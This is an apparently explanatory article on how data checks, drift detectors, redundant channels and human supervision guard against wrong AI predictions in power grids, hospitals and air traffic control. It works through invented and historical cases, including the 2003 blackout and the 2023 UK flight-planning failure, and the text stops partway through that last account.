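# Human supervision, redundancy and explainability as safeguards for AI predictions in critical systems

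## How predictions are used in critical systems, and how a wrong one does harm

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a mathematical model to past data instead of writing the rules by hand. Power grids, hospitals, air traffic control centres and industrial plants use such models to estimate things their staff cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, a patient's chance of developing sepsis, whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other, or how many hours a turbine bearing has left. These estimates, called predictive outputs, can be forecasts, risk scores, alarms or remaining-life figures. Some will be wrong, so engineers and regulators add safeguards, from checks on the incoming data to a person who can overrule the result, to keep a wrong prediction from disrupting the operation.

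A critical system is one whose failure endangers people or interrupts an essential service. Grids and industrial plants run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, from the sensor on a transmission line to the controller that opens a valve. A wrong value in operational technology can move heavy, hot or electrically live equipment or material. National cybersecurity agencies have issued joint guidance on using AI in these systems. A hospital is also a critical system, but its risk scores are usually in its records software rather than in operational technology.

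The damage a wrong prediction can do depends heavily on what comes between the prediction and a physical action. In advisory use, a person reads the prediction and decides what to do. In closed-loop use, the prediction sets an action without a person deciding in between. The distinction is less clear in practice. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), a power-system engineer says grid operators want software that shows the current state of the system, predicts what comes next and recommends a response. Such software is still advisory, but the operator now accepts or rejects an answer instead of working one out. A mock-up by Kroposki in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, shows an assistant that proposes steps such as redispatching generators and waits for a yes or a no; without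 that approval step, it would be closed-loop.

### What grid operators run today

Grid operators have described in some detail how they use these tools. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in 2025.

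ERCOT runs two machine-learning forecasts. One estimates how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid hold, in total and battery by battery. The other estimates the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can cut their use at short notice. Both look two hours ahead in five-minute steps and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in an internal web tool for spotting and analysing problems, so the forecasts are advisory.

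In a paper on its market data, ERCOT reports that most of the odd prices it analysed in the real-time market came from erroneous input data for its dispatch program, which works out how much each generator should produce at the lowest cost that the power lines allow. Staff were looking for such errors with hand-written rules, which was slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. In August 2025 ERCOT was still developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster. Its developers thought the early results looked good, but they have published no comparable figure for how long errors now last. Much of the rest of the paper lists other things ERCOT might predict, including how consumers respond to prices, which weather makes the demand forecast unreliable, and when power plants will break down.

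Other American grid operators also have a few AI tools in use and more planned. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers 15 states and Manitoba, has a machine-learning model of "net uncertainty", a single measure of how far supply and demand might stray from plan, according to a customer story by its supplier, Microsoft (2024), which gives no accuracy figures. The American Public Power Association reports that MISO also intends to use AI to detect and diagnose grid conditions in real time. The chief strategy officer of PJM, another large operator, listed forecasting, outage planning and transformer health among the possible uses, but said "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The AI tool he describes as already in place reviews applications from new power plants and is not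 used in the control room.

Some AI tools in control rooms don't make predictions. The *2025 Year in Review* from CAISO, California's grid operator, describes a pilot in which a language model helps manage requests for planned maintenance. "We're not really doing predictions here," one of the people involved says in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. An alarm assistant from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) comes closer to making them. It lets operators ask questions about grid alarms in plain English and helps them rank the urgent ones, and EPRI (2026) has recently added basic suggested actions.

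Local power utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize equipment repairs. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use, and quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. Regulators also lack a full picture of how utilities use AI. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Its definition of AI, which appears in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so utilities must list both advisory and closed-loop uses.

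For closed-loop use of a forecast at full scale, the best example is Nordic. On 4 March 2025 the grid operators of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland were due to move from manual balancing every 60 minutes to automated balancing every 15, according to Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* (Statnett is the Norwegian operator), and the new market has run since then. The cycle, as Fingrid (2024), the Finnish operator, laid it out before the launch, goes like this:

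1. Each operator forecasts the imbalance between supply and demand in each of its price zones.
2. The forecast sets the size of the request for balancing power.
3. An algorithm shared by all four countries picks the best set of bids that the available lines can carry.
4. The chosen suppliers raise or lower their output, and the cycle starts again.

If the request does not match the real imbalance, faster reserves that respond automatically must make up the difference. The first step could use any forecasting method, so the case is evidence about acting on forecasts automatically and only weak evidence about machine learning itself. The operators treated the change as a risk and bought extra fast reserve for the launch, as Svenska kraftnät's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* explains. By December 2025 the grid's frequency, which drifts when supply and demand do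 not match, had become markedly steadier. Fingrid's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (2025) attributes this partly to automated balancing, along with shorter trading periods and new batteries, but nobody has separated the effects of the three.

### Three routes to harm

A wrong prediction can cause a wrong action. After a false alarm, a plant may shut down a healthy compressor, or a doctor may give strong antibiotics to a patient with no infection. A wrong forecast can also make an existing problem worse. Suppose a region has a power surplus of 200 MW, but the forecast shows a shortage of 100 MW. An automatic request then adds 100 MW, and the fast reserves have to absorb a surplus of 300 MW instead of 200 MW.

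A wrong prediction can also mean that nobody takes a needed action. An alarm system fails this way when it misses a fault and gives no warning. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because the screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong. They are often harder to correct, too. Some power plants need many hours to start, so if operators discover in the late afternoon that a demand forecast was too low, it may be too late to start the plant that would have helped.

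False alarms also cause operators to miss real ones. Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of what a control room can face. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too fast for anyone to read them carefully. Software that ranks alarms should help, but it also causes a miss if it puts a serious alarm at the bottom of the list.

Feedback is the third route, and it can start from a prediction that was perfectly accurate. Here, acting on the prediction changes the thing predicted. Suppose a grid is short by 100 MW and the operator publishes that figure. Many suppliers react at once, each of them sensibly, and together they add 220 MW. The shortage of 100 has become a surplus of 120. They react to that as well, by cutting 264 MW, and the grid is now short by 144. Each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.2 times as large as the last, with the opposite sign:

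100, −120, 144, −173, 207, ...

After n corrections the size of the error is 100 × 1.2ⁿ, which passes 600 at the tenth. If the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the error goes from 100 to −80 to 64 and is down to about 11 in size after ten corrections. The error grows if the factor is above one and shrinks if it is below one. The factor depends on how strongly people and machines respond, so it cannot be found by studying the forecasting model alone.

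Electricity users and companies can change what happens on a grid by acting on predictions or market information. Texas charges large consumers for the transmission network according to their demand at the system's peak in each of four summer months, so these consumers try to predict the peak and switch off when they expect it. If enough of them succeed, the peak shrinks or moves to another hour. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would like to use machine learning to forecast both this behaviour and demand that reacts to prices. In Sweden, after high price volatility in the automated balancing market, an official inquiry proposed publishing balancing-market information closer to real time. Companies could then deliberately depart from their own schedules to help the system. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) weighs the expected benefits against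 unintended effects.

Testing a system before launch is a poor guide to feedback, because nobody acts on the results during a test. The Nordic operators ran their automated system in parallel with the old one before switching over. They used existing bids, and Fingrid warned that the resulting prices were not always reliable. Such a run can show whether the software works, but not how bidders will behave once the prices are real.

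Retraining can create a slower form of feedback. For example, a hospital model flags a patient, staff treat the patient early, and the patient recovers. In the records, this looks like a high score followed by no illness. If the next model is trained on those records without correcting for the treatment, it will tend to rate similar patients as safe.

### An invented grid

A small forecast error can leave a power grid short of supply. In an invented example, a grid operator forecasts a peak demand of 40,000 MW for the next day and holds 1,500 MW of reserve, so it can serve up to 41,500 MW. Ordinary forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 600 MW. The reserve therefore covers errors of up to 1,500 / 600 = 2.5 standard deviations. Demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve on about 0.6% of days, or roughly two days a year.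 On those days the operator has to import power, pay customers to cut their use or, at worst, disconnect some of them.

Now suppose the temperature feed stops updating. The weather has turned hot, but the model still receives yesterday's mild readings, so its forecast is 2,000 MW too low.

| | Working feed | Stale feed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 40,000 MW | 38,000 MW |
| Forecast plus reserve | 41,500 MW | 39,500 MW |
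| Demand to expect on such a day | 40,000 MW | 40,000 MW |
| Chance that demand exceeds forecast plus reserve | 0.6% | 80% |

The error from the stale feed uses up the whole reserve and leaves the operator 500 MW short before any ordinary forecast error is counted. The operator avoids a shortfall only if demand happens to be at least 500 MW below expectation, which has a chance of about one in five. To bring the risk of a shortfall back to 0.6% with reserve alone, the operator would have to hold 3,500 MW every day, since it does not know when the feed will fail. The forecast itself does not look wrong, because a peak of 38,000 MW is normal for this grid on a cooler day.

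The normal distribution slightly understates the operator's risk, because real demand strays far from plan more often than the distribution predicts, especially in extreme weather. Before the Texas freeze of February 2021, a typical winter peak was 57 GW and the extreme case was 67 GW. Kroposki puts the actual peak at 69 GW, though frozen power plants and gas supplies did more than the forecast to cause the blackouts that followed. The 0.6% figure is therefore best read as the risk in normal times, with every input working.

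Each safeguard would act at a different point on the day of the stale feed. Data validation checks that the data reaching a model are complete, current, plausible and similar to its training data, so it could catch a temperature that has not changed since yesterday. Redundancy means having more than one channel that can do the same job, such as a second forecast based on another weather service, in case one fails. Output limits restrict what a prediction can set in motion, for instance by requiring a minimum level of committed generation however low the forecast is. A fallback is the simpler method, manual procedure or shutdown that takes over when a prediction is unusable. Statnett's *Balanseringsprosess og fallback info til BSPer* lists fallbacks ranging from a supplier rejecting a single request to fully manual balancing. Human supervision lets a person approve an action before it happens,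 or watch the system act and intervene. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave a particular output, and here it might let a forecaster see that the low forecast came from a mild temperature reading on a hot day.

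## Checking the data that goes into the model

Data validation has to catch errors like the invented grid's stale temperature feed before the model runs. Oceanographers, whose instruments work unattended at sea, have documented such checks in detail, as in the US Integrated Ocean Observing System's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2020). A workshop briefing from QARTOD, the project behind the manual, lists eleven tests for live data, of which five are required, three strongly recommended and three suggested. Most would suit a power grid or a hospital equally well.

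### Running the stale feed through the checks

Suppose that summer demand on the invented grid rises by 200 MW per degree. Yesterday peaked at 25 °C and today will reach 35 °C, but the feed resends yesterday's 24 hourly readings. The table runs roughly from the easiest check to those that need the most outside information.

| Check | What it compares | Result for the repeated day |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Readings received with readings expected | Passes: all 24 arrive |
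| Timestamps | Time of measurement with the clock | Caught, unless software stamps the data on arrival |
| Range | Each reading with physical and seasonal limits | Passes: 25 °C is normal in summer |
| Rate of change | Each reading with the one before | Passes: the curve is smooth |
| Flat line | The last few hours with one another | Passes, though a sensor stuck on one value would not |
| Agreement between sensors | One weather station with another nearby | Caught: they differ by 10 °C |
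| Physical balance | Quantities that must add up | Does not apply to air temperature |
| Likeness to the training data | Inputs with the data used to build the model | Passes for temperature alone, caught in combination with demand |

The flat-line check misses the fault because yesterday's repeated temperatures still rise and fall normally. Software could catch the repeat by comparing each hour with the same hour a day earlier, since two days rarely match to a tenth of a degree for six hours in a row.

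Control systems also attach a quality flag to each value, but a frozen value can still be flagged as good. *Stale Data Detection*, Lindsey's guide to control-room software, defines stale data as values with good quality that "are not fluctuating in the expected manner". The definition excludes zeros because they usually stay constant, so it would miss a meter stuck at zero.

Of the five tests that QARTOD requires, only the timing test could catch the repeated day. QARTOD strongly recommends the flat-line test and only suggests the comparison with a neighbouring sensor. For a grid forecast, the neighbour comparison should rank higher, because it works whatever the timestamps show. It needs a second sensor whose readings reach the control room by another route, or both may freeze together. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments* (2021), a slide deck from one of the regional bodies that oversee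 American grid reliability, also advises using redundant data to judge data quality. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies behind the joint guidance on AI in operational technology, suggest training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses.

Likeness to the training data is harder to measure, because inputs that look ordinary one by one can form a strange combination. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way inputs usually move together. For two inputs, a and b, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, and with a correlation of r between them, it is:

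D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose temperature and morning demand have a correlation of 0.9 in summer. On the day of the stale feed, the model receives a temperature 0.5 standard deviations below average and a morning demand 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither value is unusual by itself, but together they give D² = 20.3. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 13.8 on only one day in a thousand. With the correct temperature, which was also 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² would be 2.4.

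### The residual test in power grids

Power grids can run a much stronger balance check, because physics ties their readings together. A program called a state estimator works out the voltages and power flows across a grid from all the meter readings at once. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the standard method in a simplified, linear form:

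z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H comes from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and it turns any state of the grid into the readings that the meters should then show. The estimator looks for the state x̂ that fits the readings best, and gives accurate meters more weight:

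x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds 1/σᵢ² for each meter, where σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The differences that remain between the readings and the best fit are the residuals. The test scales each residual by its meter's typical error, squares it and adds up the results:

J = Σ ((zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ) / σᵢ)²

If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m − n is the number of spare readings. The operator chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, and the distribution gives the matching threshold.

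For example, a small substation has one incoming and two outgoing lines, each with a meter whose typical error is 2 MW. The two outgoing flows are the unknowns, so one of the three readings is spare. The outgoing meters show 60 and 40 MW, and the incoming meter shows 112 MW, which is 12 MW more than the outgoing total. The best fit is 64 and 44 MW going out and 108 MW coming in. Each residual is 4 MW in size, so J = 3 × (4/2)² = 12. This is above 6.6, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, so the test raises an alarm.

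But it cannot show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. With more spare readings, engineers can remove the reading with the largest scaled residual and solve again. Liu and colleagues point out that this works well only when the errors are unrelated. When several readings go wrong together, a good reading can have the largest residual.

If the substation's data link freezes while its meters show 60, 40 and 100 MW, and the real flows double over the next hour, the old readings still add up and J is zero. The test measures only how far the readings disagree with one another and with the grid model. Errors that make the readings fit another possible state of the grid move the estimate to that wrong state without changing the residuals. Liu and colleagues proved this, confirmed it in simulations of standard test grids, and showed that it applied to every bad-data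 method then in use, since all of them relied on the size of the residuals. They were concerned with deliberate tampering, which would take detailed knowledge of the grid and access to its meters, but a frozen link can cause such errors without either. More spare readings help only if they arrive by a different route, and with no spare readings (m = n) any set of numbers fits.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

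A large J can also mean that the meters are right and H is out of date. ReliabilityFirst asks control rooms how they would tell a data fault from a model fault. Staff at MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, faced that problem before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The tools involved used no machine learning, but they depended on live data in the same way as AI prediction systems.

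MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15, the estimator produced a mismatch too large to accept. A power line was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated its status in the estimator. An analyst corrected the status and had good results by 13:07. To work on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

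His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped at 14:02 and its status had no automatic link either. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service. A phone call to neighbouring PJM eventually corrected the error. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

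Missing information about the southern Ohio line left MISO without early warnings while FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost three major lines to overgrown trees between 15:05 and 15:41. The line itself had no significant effect on the power flows where the trouble started.

In a separate failure, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the company had no alarm to warn operators that it had stopped working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that operators did not begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes. When a neighbouring utility rang to report that a line had tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the call because his own system showed no sign of it.

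The mismatch test worked at 12:15, but MISO lacked a check on the estimator. A simple alarm would have been enough, set to go off when the latest result was more than, say, ten minutes old. FirstEnergy needed a regular test signal through its alarm software. These checks might not have changed the outcome, because MISO's operators missed the alarms they did receive about FirstEnergy's equipment that afternoon. The underlying data problem also recurred. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several organisations whose estimators failed because their models did not reflect changes in a neighbour's network.

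### Drift

A trained model can become less accurate over time, even if every sensor works, because the data or the process it models changes. This change is called drift. For example, new rooftop solar panels can lower midday electricity demand.

One way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with the training data. This needs no knowledge of how the predictions turned out. The population stability index (PSI), for example, sorts the training values of one input into ten equally full bins and then counts the share of recent values in each:

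PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the recent share in bin i and qᵢ is the training share. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2, but this is unreliable for small samples. With n recent values, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, or 0.18 when n is 50.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data. With no drift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day brought 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and almost never with 250 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected strong drift on up to 90% of the days and averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. That false alarm count seems too low, because a test at the 5% significance level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single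 input, and the data had 14 inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs together, also gave few false alarms but hardly ever detected the drift, which Singh had put into one input.

The same measure did better in a hospital study that first condensed the inputs. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Because waiting for outcomes would have been slow, they ran the data through a trained classifier and compared its outputs for old and new patients over a moving 14-day window. This revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, that they did not find when they treated the COVID-19 period as a whole. They also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the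 model's accuracy fell for some groups of patients. An upgrade to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift, so a list of equipment changes would have been a poor guide to which ones mattered.

Subasri and colleagues filled missing values with the patient's last recorded value where they could. This is common and often sensible, but it replaces a missing value with an old one, so the completeness check has to come before the filling.

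The other approach watches the model's errors once the truth is known. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up each day's error e beyond a small allowance k and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Random errors mostly cancel out, while a small lasting error builds up until S passes a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM to look for growing gaps in error rates between patient groups, in 48 runs on synthetic data. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one simulated population, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. A hospital that copies its threshold from elsewhere could therefore get false alarms or miss real shifts.

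Forecast errors on a power grid pose a further difficulty because they have a long memory, which means that days with demand above forecast tend to cluster. Their running total therefore wanders even when nothing has changed. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) presents a detector that allows for this and guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. In simulations with the guarantee set at 200 days, the average was never below 1,813 days. When the memory was strong, a detector that ignored it raised a false alarm after 75 days on average.

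The guarantee delays detection. If it is five years and demand shifts by as much as a typical day's unpredictable error, the theoretical delay is 16 days for errors without memory and 350 days for errors with strong memory. For a shift twice as large, the delays are 4 and 14 days.

On real data from PJM, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 for the pandemic's drop in demand of nearly 4 GW, which it dated to 9 March, 27 days earlier. In New England, 8 of its 11 alarms over nine years matched documented events, mostly storms. The alarms hardly changed the accuracy of the forecasts, because the model was already using its recent errors to correct them. Nikseresht values the alarms because operators can use them to see when demand shifted and by how much.

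Combining the two approaches seems to help. In tests on supply-chain forecasts, *DriftGuard* (2026) detected 97.8% of drifts after 4.2 days on average, with a false positive rate of 3.2%, or about one unnecessary retraining a month. Its error-based detector alone detected 92% and took 12 days. Results like these may not carry over to messier data. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set its thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled data. On real data in their original order, which were already changing in other ways, those thresholds gave false alarms in 68 to 99% of runs. Adjusting the thresholds for those changes removed the false alarms, but also almost all ability to detect the fault under study.

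Average detection delays can also mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) leaves missed drifts out of its measure of delay, so a detector that finds only the easy cases can look fast.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise comparing a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, which matters for any check that runs often. For example, if a feed is faulty in one hour out of a thousand, an hourly check that catches 95% of faulty hours and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will raise about 8 correct alarms and 88 false ones a year. Staff will soon stop looking closely if eleven in twelve alarms are false.

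Even the faster drift detectors take days to detect drift, so they can help an operator decide when to retrain a model, but they would not catch the stale feed on the day it happened.

### A record heatwave

Correct data can look like bad data. Suppose the invented grid's temperature feed now reports a peak of 41 °C. The hottest day in the training data reached 38 °C, and the range check rejects anything above 40 °C. The reading may be a real record or a sensor fault. If it is correct, and demand keeps rising by 200 MW per degree, the grid will need 41,200 MW. If the sensor is broken and the real peak is 31 °C, the grid will need 39,200 MW.

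The operator can reject the reading, replace it with an estimate, or pass it on with a warning. The table uses the same 1,500 MW of reserve and 600 MW standard deviation as before.

| Treatment of the 41 °C reading | Forecast error if 41 °C is true | Chance of a shortfall if 41 °C is true | Forecast error if the real peak is 31 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it and keep the last accepted peak, 35 °C | 1,200 MW too low | 31% | 800 MW too high |
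| Replace it with the seasonal average, 30 °C | 2,200 MW too low | 88% | 200 MW too low |
| Replace it with an estimate from other stations, 40.5 °C or 31 °C | 100 MW too low | 1% | None |
| Pass it on with a warning | None | 0.6% | 2,000 MW too high |

If the check rejects a true record temperature and keeps the last accepted value, the safeguard itself creates a stale feed. Substituting the seasonal average is worse, because it assumes a normal day when the day is unusual. An estimate from other stations is the best choice where one is available. It does well in both cases, but only if those stations work and their readings don't hit the same 40 °C limit.

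Without one, passing the reading on is safer for this grid. Acting on a false reading of 41 °C means paying for 2,000 MW of generation that nobody needs, while rejecting a true one risks cutting off customers. The balance can differ in other conditions, such as winter, when a falsely high temperature would make the model underestimate heating demand. Stopping the system over unusual data can be worse than either using or discarding them, as in 2023, when one valid flight plan stopped the UK's automatic flight-planning system.

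The zero error in the last row also depends on the model being able to extrapolate. A model built only from decision trees cannot, because beyond 38 °C it keeps giving roughly its 38 °C prediction. Here that would be 40,600 MW, with a 7% chance of a shortfall. Nikseresht avoids this by using a physical formula for the response to temperature and trees only for limited corrections. Even a formula may be wrong in record heat, since demand levels off once every air conditioner is running at full power.

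Oceanographers usually flag suspect data instead of deleting them. QARTOD's *Quality Assurance of Real Time Oceanographic Data* explains that flags let both users and automated processes control what happens to the data later. In advisory use, a forecaster who sees a flag can call the weather service, but nobody reads the flags in closed-loop use, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the system will do with a flagged value.

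## Redundancy and the independence of channels

A second forecast can expose an error that every data check misses. If the invented grid also bought a forecast based on another weather service, the two forecasts would differ by about 2,000 MW on the day of the stale feed. A second forecast based on the same feed would contain the same error, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

Redundant channels can be identical copies (duplication) or differ in design, data or method (diversity). Two channels are statistically independent if one is no more likely to fail when the other has failed. Engineers can choose duplication or diversity when they design a system, but they can only measure or assume independence.

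### The arithmetic of a common cause

If two channels each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as a shared weather feed. If p is the chance that one channel fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

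The common causes contribute 0.1% and the separate ones 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or roughly one day in two and a half years, which is eleven times the figure for independent channels.

A third channel makes it possible to vote. The vote goes wrong when at least two of the three fail:

P(vote wrong) ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

| Event | Independent channels | A tenth of failures have a common cause |
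|---|---|---|
| One channel fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels both fail | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three fail | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The third copy helps on the six or seven days a year when exactly one of two channels fails, because a vote can show which one to ignore, but it does not make wrong results rarer. No number of copies can bring the risk below βp, here 0.1%. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 5% would almost halve the risk for two channels, to 0.06%.

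Forecasts rarely match exactly, so voting among them usually means taking the middle value. If two of three demand forecasts use the same frozen temperature feed, the middle value will normally be one of the two wrong forecasts.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have tried to make software channels independent by having separate people write the same program. This technique, called N-version programming, runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority answer. It is modeled on hardware redundancy, where spare parts work well because physical wear affects each part separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that redundancy cannot be assumed to work as well against design faults in software.

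In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

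Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed on all of those cases, although chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

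The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

Voting still helped a good deal. An average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one.

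Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for its casual programming process, inadequate testing and overly small problem. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

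In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults is a poor test of independence. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification.

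The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's view is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of their critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Voting again reduced failures, from 0.6% of cases for single programs to 0.02% for groups of three. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations which assume independence can be far too optimistic, not that the technique is useless. All these programs were small and written by students, so the size of the effect in industrial software is uncertain.

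*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify the assumption that channels fail independently when the required reliability is very high. The usual limit for critical systems on airliners is one failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

### Machine learning models that err together

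N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). However, the models may make the same mistakes as each other.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Error agreement matters more for detection, because two different wrong answers still reveal that there is an error.

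When two language models both answer a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several sets of models, the largest with 349. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. Real models agreed much more often, and two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to agree more. More accurate models did too, so an operator who picks the two most accurate models may get channels that are less independent.

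When models tend to make the same mistakes, a vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote gave weak models as much weight as strong ones and an operator may not know in advance which model is best.

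With numerical forecasts, the usual way to combine models is to average them. If n forecasts have the same typical error σ, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, so the figure for current models may differ. The table shows how much averaging would reduce the typical error.

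| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 7 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.77 | 8% | 10% | 12% |

ERCOT's main forecast is the average of seven models, so the benefit of averaging depends heavily on how much their errors differ. An operator can calculate this from its own past forecasts, but not from results from language models. It should look at the worst days separately, because models whose errors differ on ordinary days may still fail together in a storm.

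### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control, lost its automatic flight-plan processing on a public holiday, one of the busiest travel days of the year. The system used no machine learning, and it had a backup. NATS (2023) published a preliminary report a week later, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives a fuller history.

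1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added some waypoints (named points along the route) and sent the plan to NATS at 08:32.
2. The NATS software had to extract the UK part of the route. It found the entry point and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan.
3. The first two candidates did not appear there. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
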